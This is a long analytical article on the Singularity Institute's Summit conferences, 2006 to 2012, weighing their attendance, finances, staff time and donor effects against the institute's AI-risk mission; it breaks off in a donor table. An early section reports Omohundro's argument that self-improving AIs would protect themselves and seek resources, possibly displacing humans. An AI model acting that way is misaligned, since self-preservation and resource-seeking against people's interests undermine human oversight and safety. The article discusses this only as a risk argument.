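# Whether the Singularity Summits served the Singularity Institute's AI risk mission

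## What were the Singularity Summits, and who ran them?

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on the future of technology. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, ran it from 2006 to 2012 in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. Several hundred people usually came to hear talks on artificial intelligence, robotics, brain science, longer lifespans and other subjects. The institute's own work had a far narrower focus, AI risk, which is the danger that AI more capable than people causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In December 2012 the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation that teaches leaders about fast-moving technologies, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

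### The institute and what it feared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000, and at first they meant to build a self-improving AI themselves. The institute's tax returns from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The wording of the mission moved towards safety over the following years. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) gives the aim as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", without specifying who would create it.

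Outsiders could easily miss the change. In April 2006, a reader commenting on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, quoted the institute's website, where the institute still promised to hasten the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) for its benefits. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. Michael Anissimov, who had joined as advocacy director in 2004, wrote that everyone was "horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster".

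The fear rests on an argument about feedback. AI systems get better at more and more tasks, and designing AI is itself a task. Once a machine does it better than people do, the machine can improve its own design, and the improved version is then better placed to make the next improvement. AI might then go quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, which the institute called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007), who traced the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. The process feeds itself if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies away if it sets off fewer. Bailey (2007), reporting from that year's Summit in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, relayed Yudkowsky's illustration of the speed involved, in which a mind running a million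 times faster than a human brain would get through a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

This loop would not necessarily produce an AI that is kind to people. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advised the institute, argued at the same Summit that self-improving AIs would behave like perfectly rational economic agents. He said they would protect themselves and seek more resources, which could make them dangerous competitors for people. Such an AI could do harm without hating anyone. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) warns that advanced AI could displace human civilisation as a side effect of using the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

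The institute's proposed remedy was Friendly AI, its name both for advanced AI whose goals stay beneficial to people and for the research meant to make such AI possible. Much of the difficulty is in keeping the goals beneficial, because a system that keeps rewriting itself has to preserve its goals through every rewrite, even when its basic picture of what the world contains has changed. Choosing the goals is hard too. Yudkowsky asked the 2007 audience to imagine the ancient Greeks building their values into an AI, which would presumably have vetoed a later civilisation that outlawed slavery.

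All this work was theoretical, and few people were doing it. In 2011 the institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It therefore had to solve the open problems and also find the people and money to do so. The Summit was part of its recruiting and fundraising.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

Speakers at the Summits used the word "singularity" in different senses. For Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), it meant that technology would improve at an exponential pace until it transformed human life, mostly for the better. In the press release for the first Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that they could converse well enough to be taken for people. By the 2040s,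 he said, civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent". He expected people to merge with machines rather than be taken over by them, adding computer intelligence to their own until the difference stopped mattering.

Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. His 2007 essay distinguishes this idea from Kurzweil's and from the novelist Vernor Vinge's. Vinge held that nobody can foresee what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive, because predicting them would take a mind as good as theirs. Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of the three ideas supported one another but the strong versions contradicted one another. For example, someone who extends today's smooth curve of computing progress to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human AI will not bend the curve. An intelligence explosion would bend it sharply, since research would then run at the speed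 of transistors instead of neurons. He found it "very annoying" when people mashed the three ideas into "Singularity paste", and he gave a talk on the distinction at the 2007 Summit.

If progress follows a predictable curve towards a mostly good end, the sensible responses are to invest, stay healthy and wait. If the outcome instead depends on which goals an AI has when it starts improving itself, somebody has to work out those goals beforehand, and the institute's research becomes urgent. The two views overlapped. Kurzweil's question for the 2006 programme included how humans would "stay in control", and in The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a report on the 2010 Summit, his hopeful forecast depended on people avoiding the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Still, someone could attend a whole Summit and accept accelerating change without taking in the argument for Friendly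 AI.

### Seven conferences

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Summit, free of charge, on a single day in May 2006. The institute was only one of six co-sponsors, alongside Kurzweil's website and the hedge fund of Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. When a Fight Aging! post called the institute the main force behind the event, Emerson wrote in to say that this was "partially accurate" but that the event was Stanford's. The institute organised the 2007 Summit itself, and in the news release, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) said that he had created the Summit. The next year's press release, reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), credits Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders, while MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page credits the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. These accounts are broadly consistent, as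 Emerson was running the institute at the time, but the later ones omit Stanford.

| Year | Date and place | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford University | over 1,800 |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | about 600 or about 1,000 |
| 2008 | 25 October, Montgomery Theater, San Jose | 500 (sold out) |
| 2009 | 3–4 October, 92nd Street Y, New York | over 800 |
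| 2010 | 14–15 August, Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | about 600 |
| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | – |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, Masonic Center, San Francisco | over 600 |

These counts vary in reliability. The 2006 count comes from a blogger who had worked with Emerson on the event and who also reported a waiting list of another 1,000 people. The life-extension blog Fight Aging! quoted the blogger in *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. The lower 2007 figure comes from Bailey, who attended as a reporter for Reason magazine, and the higher from a speaker, Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. The 2008 figure, from The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008*, matches the registration limit that Klein (2008) had announced beforehand in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*. The New York figure comes from Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), and the 2010 figure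 is an attendee's estimate in Planet Earth and Humanity's *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* (2010). The institute itself supplied the last figure, in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

Even allowing for some loose counting, attendance at the Summits did not grow. In August 2011 the institute wrote in its *Strategic Plan* that the Summit "attracts about 1,000 attendees", and according to the MIRI page it regularly drew over 800. Only the free Stanford day clearly passed 1,000. The 2012 audience fell short of the more than 800 people promised in the June announcement, RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012). Attendance is a poor measure of interest, though, because the ticket price rose from nothing to several hundred dollars and the San Jose theatre could not have held more people.

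The 2006 and 2008 Summits each lasted a day, and the other five ran over a weekend. MIRI says the usual programme had about 25 speakers. Their subjects varied widely. In 2012, Temple Grandin spoke on how different people think, Steven Pinker on the history of violence, and the science writer Carl Zimmer on viruses. Stuart Armstrong spoke that year on how badly people predict AI, and the institute's director on the promise and peril of the Singularity.

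### Who was in charge

Three people led the institute during the Summit years. Emerson became executive director in March 2004, oversaw the move from Atlanta to the Bay Area in 2005, and stepped down early in 2009 after three Summits. Michael Vassar announced himself as president that February and led the institute through the next three. He left soon after the October 2011 Summit to help found a medical company. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November and was in charge for only one Summit, the last before the sale.

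From 2010 Amy Willey (later Amy Willey Labenz) did most of the practical work of running the Summits. She came as an intern in September 2009, uncovered a theft of nearly $119,000 by a former contractor two months later, and was chief operating officer by April 2010. She was executive producer of the last three Summits. Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow and best-known writer, focused on other work. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, an online forum on rationality that became the institute's other main route to supporters. Because the Summits and LessWrong overlapped in time, many people could have met the institute through both, which makes it hard to credit the Summit with a particular recruit or gift.

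The two famous participants, Kurzweil and Thiel, were not on the institute's staff. Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits, once by video link, and co-founded Singularity University, which eventually bought the Summit. Thiel moderated the first Summit with Emerson, was master of ceremonies at the second and spoke at several more. He was by then an important donor and had joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006.

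### What there is to weigh

Muehlhauser wrote in December 2012 that the institute had spent twelve years largely on movement-building, by which he meant gaining supporters and potential researchers rather than doing the research. The Summit could have helped with that by earning money from tickets and sponsors, bringing in donors, drawing researchers to AI risk, and introducing the institute to scientists and investors whom a small charity would not otherwise meet. It could also have taken up staff time, distracted the institute's leaders, and led the public to associate the institute with an optimistic futurism it did not share.

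Only gains beyond what would have happened without the Summit count as its benefits. Thiel backed a drive to match other people's donations, up to $100,000, but it ended in February 2006, three months before the Stanford event. Emerson wrote that April that Thiel had got involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. The Summit therefore didn't bring in that money. The conferences may have contributed to Thiel's later gifts by keeping him interested, but that would need evidence.

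Costs need similar care, because the largest may never appear in the accounts. An opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money or time. In December 2011 the institute had seven staff, and Anissimov (2011) wrote in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* that two of them, Willey and Muehlhauser, were working hard to expand the Summit. If Muehlhauser would otherwise have spent those weeks finishing a research paper, the institute lost that paper by holding the conference, even if ticket sales covered his salary.

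## What did the institute say the conference was for?

The institute said the Summit would teach the public about the Singularity, raise money, and bring in people who could help. It cited public understanding in its announcements from the start and openly added fundraising in 2008. It explained the Summit's role in finding people most clearly in documents from 2011 and 2012, when most of the conferences were over.

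### The announcements, 2006 to 2010

In the press release for the free one-day conference at Stanford, an associate director of the host programme promised a "public discussion" among people who disagreed about whether the Singularity was good, dangerous or likely at all. In its own paragraph at the end of the release that Yudkowsky posted, the institute described its goal as building a community of gifted researchers to work on beneficial AI and global catastrophic risks, but the release does not connect that goal to the conference.

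The institute first explained the event in its own name in a 2007 release. Emerson wrote that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues of advanced AI, and that he meant the Summit to widen the discussion. He said the institute was charging $50, rather than the hundreds of dollars such events normally cost, to attract a large crowd. In the same release, the institute set out three long-term goals: research on safe AI, public understanding of what such AI would mean for society, and education for students who might enter the field. It gave the Summit as an example of its work on public understanding.

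A year later Yudkowsky was more open about money. In the announcement preserved in *Singularity Summit 2008*, he wrote that past Summits had been media successes but not fundraising successes, so Emerson was trying something different and registration would cost "actual money". Donors including Thiel promised two dollars for every dollar spent on registration. Yudkowsky's remark suggests that the institute had hoped from the beginning to raise money, although neither of the earlier releases mentions fundraising.

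In *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation*, McCabe (2010) told buyers that their ticket, which cost $685 at the door, was a tax-deductible donation and that almost all of it would support research and academic work. Yet in July 2011 the institute asked donors for money partly to "stage the upcoming Singularity Summit" (MIRI, 2011). The Summit could have funded research and still needed donations if the institute had to pay for a venue months before most of the ticket money arrived. Its 2011 plan does mention recurring cash shortages from meeting payroll and renting event spaces. Still, a donor could not have worked out from these statements which activity was subsidising the other.

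The stated subject of the conference grew broader. The 2007 release was about the "promise and peril of advanced AI". The 2008 release referred to a "visionary community" and "complex, long-term issues". A 2009 release that McCabe also posted described a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", which is close to Kurzweil's vocabulary. According to the official wording in *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the event would further understanding of "a controversial idea", the singularity scenario. Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010) quoted the same line from the next year's website. People reading these texts could learn that the host studied benefits and risks, but not that its staff feared a disaster. The institute's own mission was moving towards safety in those years, so the conference's stated subject was growing further from it. But announcements are advertising,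 and broad wording sells more tickets, so the private aim may not have changed at all.

Even people inside the institute described the Summit's role inconsistently. In its winter 2010 appeal, the institute said it pursued its mission "through its research, the Singularity Summit, and public education", which makes the conference one of three main activities. A few weeks later, in February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, asked the staff to lay out everything they were doing. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), they talked about Yudkowsky's books on rationality, academic papers, the visiting fellows and a panel of experts that Vassar wanted to set up. They also named "evangelism" as a broad aim, by which they meant interesting more people in order to prepare for a future Friendly AI team. The Summit came up only when Karnofsky asked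 about finances, and they said only that it made slightly more than it cost. Willey, who ran the conference, later commented on the notes but added nothing about its purpose. The next Summit was eight months away, so the omission may mean little, but if the staff had thought of the Summit as their main tool for evangelism, this was an obvious time to say so.

### The 2011 plan

The institute published its first strategic plan in August 2011, after five Summits. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled spending over a hundred hours on it as an intern, working with everyone in the organisation, and said the board ratified it. The plan is therefore the best record of what the institute as a whole thought the Summit was for. But it justifies a conference that already existed, and it didn't last long. The post that released it, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence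 Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), now has a notice calling the plan obsolete and pointing to the priorities for 2013.

The Singularity Institute set itself three core strategies: to solve open research problems, to gain people and other resources, and to run the organisation better. The Summit is the first item under the second strategy. The institute said it would continue the Summit because it was "beginning to yield a profit while also reaching more people with our message". It listed two tasks, which were to look for corporate sponsors and to expand the Summit abroad if the events could be run profitably. (It had already held offshoots in Australia and Salt Lake City.) Neither task involved following up with attendees or giving AI risk more of the programme.

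In the next entry, for LessWrong, the institute instead planned to recruit supporters, solve research problems with readers, and improve local meetups. The plan also has a separate list of ways to find researchers, which includes visiting universities, getting to know professors, and going to programming contests and mathematics olympiads, but not the Summit.

The Summit is listed last among the institute's four top priorities for 2011–2012. The other three are research, outreach and fundraising, and a better-run organisation. The list is unnumbered, so the order may not be a ranking, but the wording also suggests that the Summit was a lower priority. Research would make "direct progress on our core mission", and the rationality community had been "a critical source of funding and talent". The institute made a more modest claim for the Summit, its best-known event, which "spreads our core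 message, raises funds, and sometimes brings new top-level researchers" to problems related to AI.

Other passages in the plan are more favorable to the Summit. Vassar wrote in his opening letter that the institute had become "a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors", and immediately followed this with the Summit's attendance and press coverage. The section on the institute's current situation names several speakers who went on to do relevant work. The plan also says the Summit could keep growing "without additional funds", whereas hiring two more researchers would have to wait until yearly fundraising rose by $500,000. By that reasoning, the Summit took no money away from research, but the plan does not estimate how much staff time it used.

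*Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* proposed moving rationality training to a new organisation so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, one reader soon asked why the same reasoning did not apply to the Summit, and warned that a suspicious person might guess that the training had enemies inside the institute and the Summit had none. Another reader answered that donors expected their money to go to AI research and related work, in which he included the Summits, and that teaching people to think better was a different goal. A third speculated that rationality training could grow into a programme in every major city and take up all the institute's attention unless somebody separated the two.

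Muehlhauser replied that the institute might spin off the Summit at some point, but that rationality training was the higher priority, and he also pointed to the third reader's comment. The first reader said he wasn't asking the institute to give up the Summit. He wanted the plan to say how the conference fitted the narrower mission when rationality training did not, and nobody in the thread explained this. Muehlhauser's answer shows that he did not think the institute had to own the Summit, more than a year before the sale that Singularity University (2012) announced. He went further in his video answers later in 2011, saying that the institute might drop its outreach and keep only a core Friendly AI team if the growing movement for effective charity proved much better at mobilising people.

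### How a conference could reduce AI risk

Nowhere in the plan did the institute spell out how a weekend of talks would make AI safer. Its remarks imply two routes. In one, the Summit makes a surplus and the institute spends it on research. In the other, the Summit changes what somebody does, and that takes several steps:

1. A person who does not already know the argument about AI risk comes to the Summit and hears it there. To check this, the institute would have needed to ask attendees what they knew beforehand, and to look at its own programme. Of the 24 sessions that MIRI lists for 2011, one has Friendly AI in its title, though other speakers may well have raised the subject.
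2. The person finds the argument convincing and gets to know the staff. Records of who got in touch after each Summit, and what came of it, would show how often this happened.
3. The person gives money, starts relevant research or persuades others. Gifts are the easiest to check, because the institute could compare the date of a first gift with the date of a first Summit. For a researcher, one would want to know what they were working on before.
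4. They would not have done it anyway. The institute could at least have asked new donors and researchers how they first came across it.
5. The money or the work actually lowers the risk. Attendance records can't help here, since the answer depends on whether the institute's research was any good.

The surplus route has far fewer steps, because someone who came for the robots and forgot Yudkowsky's talk had still paid for a ticket. It depends only on honest accounts, including staff time, and on the last step. The two routes may also call for different conferences. Famous speakers on many subjects probably sell more tickets, while a programme mostly about AI risk would teach the argument to more of the attendees. The institute did not discuss this trade-off in its plan, and the two tasks it set for the Summit both favour the surplus.

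Karnofsky's case shows how the second route can fail partway. In June 2010 he wrote on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, that he did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors, and that he would attend that summer's Summit to learn more. He encouraged interested readers to do the same. The following February he told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was still "a pretty long way from sold" on their team and approach. He had believed in the risk before the Summit but lacked confidence in the institute. He also remarked that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission. As a professional sceptic he was hardly a typical attendee, but any large donor would have had to overcome the same doubt.

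*SIAI* (2011), an outside supporter's review of the institute's tax filings, argued that the Summit raised awareness of the institute's work, built networks of people who could do it, and generated funding. The reviewer also argued, as the plan had not, that favourable press coverage would make strange ideas familiar, so experts who feared for their reputations would become more willing to work on them. He reasoned that any convert the conference produced was effectively free because the conference covered its costs, but this is true only if the staff had no better use for their time. He acknowledged that conferences are hard to evaluate because many of their benefits come later. His evidence of success was attendance, revenue and press coverage, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind about AI.

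The institute could trace where its support came from when it tried. In the same video answers, Muehlhauser estimated that Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was responsible for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the summer 2011 fundraising drive. The estimate is rough, but it is the kind of figure the third step requires. He gave no such estimate for the Summit, although that year's had just taken place.

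### The 2012 proposals

In early summer 2012, Muehlhauser wrote a series of posts for donors, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, each with a concrete proposal and cost estimates. The proposals included a scholarly wiki on AI risk, short introductions to important topics, a document of open problems in Friendly AI, and ways to reach young people talented in mathematics or computing. The series looked finished by the time John Maxwell asked LessWrong for more ideas in *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*, and it had no entry for the Summit.

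The institute may still have thought the conference reduced risk. The series covered what extra donations would buy, and the institute had already said that the Summit could grow without any. Muehlhauser's next statement on the subject also supports this reading. In July 2012, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a response to a long public critique by Karnofsky, he listed the Summit among the institute's effective ways of finding new people and did not mention ticket income. He called it a "mainstream-aimed" conference that brought in people who later made significant contributions, and gave two examples, the donor and board member Tomer Kagan and the philosopher David Chalmers.

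Two of the posts were about building a community of AI risk researchers and reaching young talent, which the Summit was also supposed to do. If Muehlhauser had compared the conference with these efforts, and estimated the staff time it used and the number of people it brought in, donors could have seen whether it was an efficient way to find researchers.

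## Did the conference pay for itself once staff time is counted?

From about 2010 the Summit probably covered its own expenses, with little left over. In February 2011 the institute's staff described it as "(slightly)" revenue-positive. Two of the institute's four full-time employees, Willey and Vassar, had put a lot of work into it. A few weeks of both salaries would have used up a small surplus, unless the institute had already counted their pay among the conference's costs.

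### Tickets and bills

The institute began reporting programme income, meaning money a charity earns from its activities rather than receives as gifts, in its 2007 tax return. All of that income came from the Summit, according to *SIAI*, the outside review of the returns up to 2009. The reviewer also wrote that the conference was free until 2008, but this must be a mistake, because Emerson had announced a $50 fee for 2007.

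The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. An audience of 600 to 1,000 people, all paying full price, would have brought in $30,000 to $50,000. Unless sponsors made up the difference, the institute lost at least $50,000 on the event. This fits Yudkowsky's remark in 2008 that past Summits had not been fundraising successes.

After that, the reviewer found, costs rose every year and income from registrations and sponsors kept pace. He wrote that the Summit first produced a surplus in 2010. But he did not yet have the 2010 return, so he must have used another source, perhaps the institute's staff, whom he had consulted about donations. He also repeated a claim that the 2010 Summit was the largest so far, but the attendance counts contradict it.

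The later returns are in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in a public database of charity filings.

| Year | Ticket price | Programme income | Cost or result of the Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | free | none | – |
| 2007 | $50 | – | cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | – | – | income kept pace with costs |
| 2009 | – | – | income kept pace with costs |
| 2010 | $485 to $685 | $158,891 | "(slightly)" positive |
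| 2011 | $585, or $485 with a discount | $282,134 | "beginning to yield a profit" |
| 2012 | $635 in early August | $295,086 | – |

In 2013, the first year without a Summit, programme income fell to $1,203, so nearly all of the earlier income probably came from the conference. Some may have come from rationality courses, which the institute also ran in 2011 and which moved to a separate organisation at about the time of the sale.

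The 2010 income looks low for the ticket prices. About 600 people came, so income averaged roughly $265 each, while the cheapest standard ticket cost $485. Discounts may explain part of the gap. McCabe had advertised $100 off for students and for anyone who referred a friend paying full price, and a student who found four such friends before the end of June could attend for free. Speakers, reporters and volunteers presumably came free as well. The institute may also have recorded part of the ticket money as contributions, since McCabe told buyers that a ticket was a tax-deductible donation. In that case the Summit earned more than the programme line shows. The gap had narrowed by 2012, when income averaged up to $490 per attendee and a ticket cost $635.

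The institute had trouble finding other ways to pay for the event. When a LessWrong reader complained in 2011 that a similar conference for sceptics cost $65, someone from the institute replied that the Summit had more famous speakers but few corporate sponsors or paid booths. To save money in 2010, the institute served food at a nearby bakery café instead of paying the hotel's caterers. But it had also hired a 1,100-seat ballroom that year, and nearly half the seats were empty if the attendance estimate is right.

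ProPublica's summaries do not divide the institute's spending by programme, so they do not show what the later Summits cost. The full returns may include those costs, as the 2007 return gave a cost for a Summit. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists the returns for every year from 2000 to 2022, along with an independent accountant's review for 2012.

Six months after its staff spoke to Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute called the Summit a growing source of funding. In December 2011, a supporter pointed out that the institute had listed the Summit first among the things new donations would help fund. He thought this was a weak appeal because the conference generally broke even or made a little money, so it didn't need his donation.

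These descriptions are hard to reconcile with what McCabe told ticket buyers in June 2010, that almost all of their money would support research and academic work. Six months after that Summit, the staff said it had barely covered its costs. If so, most of the ticket money must have gone on the conference rather than the work buyers were told it would support, unless sponsors paid for nearly everything.

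The institute kept asking donors to help pay for the event. In July 2012, it told newsletter subscribers that gifts to its summer drive would fund research and help stage the coming Summit (MIRI, 2012). The timing of payments could again explain this, or the staff may not have expected ticket sales to cover the full cost.

### How large was the surplus?

"Slightly" may have meant about $14,000, although this is a guess from rough figures. The staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent about $500,000 a year. This included $226,000 for four salaries and about $180,000 ($15,000 a month) for the visiting fellows programme, which brought people to live and work with the institute for a few months. That leaves about $94,000 for everything else, less than the 2007 Summit alone had cost. The staff may therefore have left the Summit out of the total because it paid for itself.

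The institute reported spending $644,669 in its return for 2010, about $145,000 more than the staff's figure. If the whole difference was the cost of the Summit, then programme income of $158,891 left a surplus of about $14,000. That surplus depends heavily on the staff's figure, which is a round number. If the other spending was $450,000, the Summit lost about $36,000, and if it was $550,000, the Summit made about $64,000. Karnofsky published all the financial figures as rough estimates.

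The 2013 accounts allow a similar check on the last Summit. Between 2012 and 2013 the institute's spending fell by about $612,000, while its programme income fell by about $294,000. By then it no longer ran the Summit or the rationality training, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). If the 2012 Summit broke even, it cost about the $295,000 that it brought in, and other cuts must account for the remaining $317,000 or so. Much of that could have been CFAR, because the institute had spent heavily on launching it. But the figures would also fit a Summit that lost money.

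The institute may not have known the answer for most of these years. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser listed among the improvements of 2012 that the institute "began tracking costs and predicted benefits for all major projects". It had run six Summits by then. The staff could have known from invoices and ticket sales that the conference had made a little money without working out how much of their own time it had taken.

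Running the conference also put the institute's money at risk, though this never appeared as a cost because nothing went badly wrong. At the end of 2011 the institute had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $430,443. If the 2012 Summit cost about as much as it earned, the institute committed the equivalent of two thirds of those assets to a single weekend. It would not have lost all of that in a bad year, since some tickets would still have sold, but a cancelled Summit could have wiped out many years of small surpluses.

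### Adding the salaries

Muehlhauser said Willey and Vassar were mainly responsible for building up the event. In February 2011 Willey earned about $50,000 a year and Vassar about $60,000. Nobody published how they divided their time, so the shares of their time in the following table are invented. They illustrate how much the answer depends on staff time, using two possible surpluses, one close to the guess for 2010 and one much larger.

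| Case | Willey's time | Vassar's time | Cost of that time | Result if the surplus was $15,000 | Result if the surplus was $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 5% | $15,500 | $500 loss | $34,500 gain |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | $37,000 | $22,000 loss | $13,000 gain |
| High | 80% | 40% | $64,000 | $49,000 loss | $14,000 loss |

If Willey and Vassar each spent the same share of the year on the Summit, the cost of their time would use up a $10,000 surplus at 9% of the year, or less than five weeks each. It would use up a $25,000 surplus at 23%, or about twelve weeks each, and a $50,000 surplus at 45%.

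The middle case seems the most plausible for 2010. Willey had over twenty speakers and several hundred guests to organise, and she was still busy with the Summit in December 2011, two months after that year's event. But her other duties as chief operating officer make 80% look too high. The Vassar project that staff described to Karnofsky was the panel of experts, not the Summit.

In the middle case, the Summit needed a surplus of $37,000 to cover these two people's time. That is 23% of programme income in 2010, which is more than a slight margin, so the 2010 Summit probably lost money once staff time is counted. In 2012 the same $37,000 was only 13% of programme income, so the later Summits had a better chance of covering it. But the institute's payroll had also grown, from about $201,000 in 2010 to $428,000 in 2012, and more people may have been helping, as Muehlhauser did in late 2011.

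This estimate could be too harsh if the institute had already counted some staff pay as a conference expense. In its 2009 return, it similarly listed $83,934 as the expense of Yudkowsky's online essays on rationality, apparently just his ordinary salary. If the staff had included Willey's pay when they told Karnofsky that the Summit was slightly positive, the table subtracts the cost of her time twice. But the conversation was short and the figures were rough, so "revenue-positive" more likely meant that tickets and sponsors had covered the bills.

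The estimate is also too generous because the table leaves out interns, volunteers, and the researchers who prepared talks, and because it values staff time at the institute's salaries, which were low. In the discussion under *SIAI*, one reader put Vassar's pay at $52,000 and thought that was not much for San Francisco or New York. Another had heard from programmers who had moved to San Francisco that a salary below $90,000 there would feel like subsistence. If the institute would have had to pay $90,000 to replace each staff member, a $25,000 surplus would be gone once they spent 14% of their time on the conference, instead of 23%.

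The sums were small even by the institute's standards. A surplus of $15,000 would have paid for one month of the visiting fellows programme, or five months of the researcher Anna Salamon's $36,000 salary. A loss of $22,000 would have been a little over 3% of the institute's spending in 2010. Ticket sales therefore did very little to fund research that year. If the conference was worth running, it was mainly for the people it brought in, and a loss of this size was a modest price for that.

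### Did the Summit crowd out research?

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post, reproduced part of Karnofsky's long public review from May 2012, including his complaint of an "overall disconnect between SI's goals and its activities". He wrote that the institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than developing AI or theory, and that it published little for the number of people it had. If he was right, the large annual conference is an obvious possible cause.

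However, Karnofsky did not name the Summit. He listed LessWrong posts, rationality training, the popular books that Yudkowsky was writing, and unspecified "other activities", which might have included the conference. He had not forgotten the Summit, because he discussed it in the same critique when he asked why well-known people supported the institute. He also had only public information, and an outsider could see Yudkowsky's posts far more easily than how Willey spent the working week.

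His list fits the staff's account of February 2011, in which none of the researchers was working on the Summit, although the next one was still months away. Two were preparing work for an artificial general intelligence conference at Google.

The Summit took up some of the researchers' time. *SIAI* reproduces a list of ten papers and talks by the institute's people in 2009, including four talks at that year's Summit. Salamon gave two, and Yudkowsky and the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel, gave one each. A talk can be a sensible use of a researcher's week, particularly if it forces them to write down an argument clearly. But a talk to a general audience adds less to the theory of Friendly AI than a paper does, and it is odd to see so many in a list of research output.

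In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser compared the institute's progress with its plan from a year earlier and judged that it was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be by now". Research and other plans had fallen behind, which he said was largely because the institute had put so much into launching CFAR. He didn't blame the Summit, which he listed only as a priority the institute had met. The comparison came two months before the 2012 conference, when much of that year's work on it was still to come, so it is weaker evidence about 2012 than about 2011.

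He also reported that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. This is the best evidence that the Summit did not prevent research, because the institute ran a full-sized conference that same year. But by January 2013 Muehlhauser had added that some of the papers scheduled for 2012 had slipped to 2013, and Karnofsky's complaint about output suggests that the earlier total was very low. Contributions also rose from about $664,000 in 2011 to just over $1 million in 2012, so the institute could afford both more research and a conference. Its researchers might have published still more without the Summit.

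Research on AI risk would not have gained much directly from Willey's or Vassar's time, since neither was working on AI theory. Without the Summit, Vassar would probably have spent more time on his panel of experts or on meeting potential supporters. The institute could have hired a researcher instead of an organiser, but it would then have lost the ticket income that helped pay for the organiser. Muehlhauser's time is the clearest possible loss to research, because he wrote about AI risk himself.

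Willey's work on the Summit more likely took time away from administration. Muehlhauser listed the institute's first comprehensive donor database, a regular newsletter, and better management and accounting throughout the organisation among the achievements of 2012. These are ordinary jobs for a chief operating officer, and a twelve-year-old charity might have been expected to do them sooner. Good controls were valuable to the institute, since the theft that Willey uncovered in 2009 came to more than a fifth of that year's budget and far more than the Summit probably earned in 2010. The delay may have had other causes, including Vassar's priorities and a shortage of staff. Willey also helped to make many of these improvements while she was running the last Summit, so it was possible to do both jobs.

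The Summit may also have taken up the leaders' attention, which is harder to value in dollars than salaries. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), an appeal published after the sale, described the institute as "making a profound transition" now that the Summit and the rationality training had both left. Its leaders evidently thought the two activities together had shaped the institute. Because both left within months of each other, the transition can't be used to work out how much of the freed effort had been going to the Summit. Muehlhauser's remarks in August suggest that CFAR had taken the larger share, at least in 2012.

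## Did the conference bring in donors?

The institute named one donor it had gained through the Summit, Tomer Kagan, who gave a total of $26,500. Its largest backers of the period, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, eventually gave more than $1.6 million each, and both had other reasons to take an interest. But they took part in the Summit, which may have helped keep them giving.

| Donor | Gifts | First contact with the institute or its ideas | Link to the Summit |
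|---|---|---|---|
| Tomer Kagan | $26,500 in all | the Summit | came through it |
| Peter Thiel | match of up to $100,000 in 2005–06; $125,000 in 2007; $250,000 in the year to February 2011; $1,627,000 in all from his foundation | unknown, but before the first Summit | came another way, then took part |
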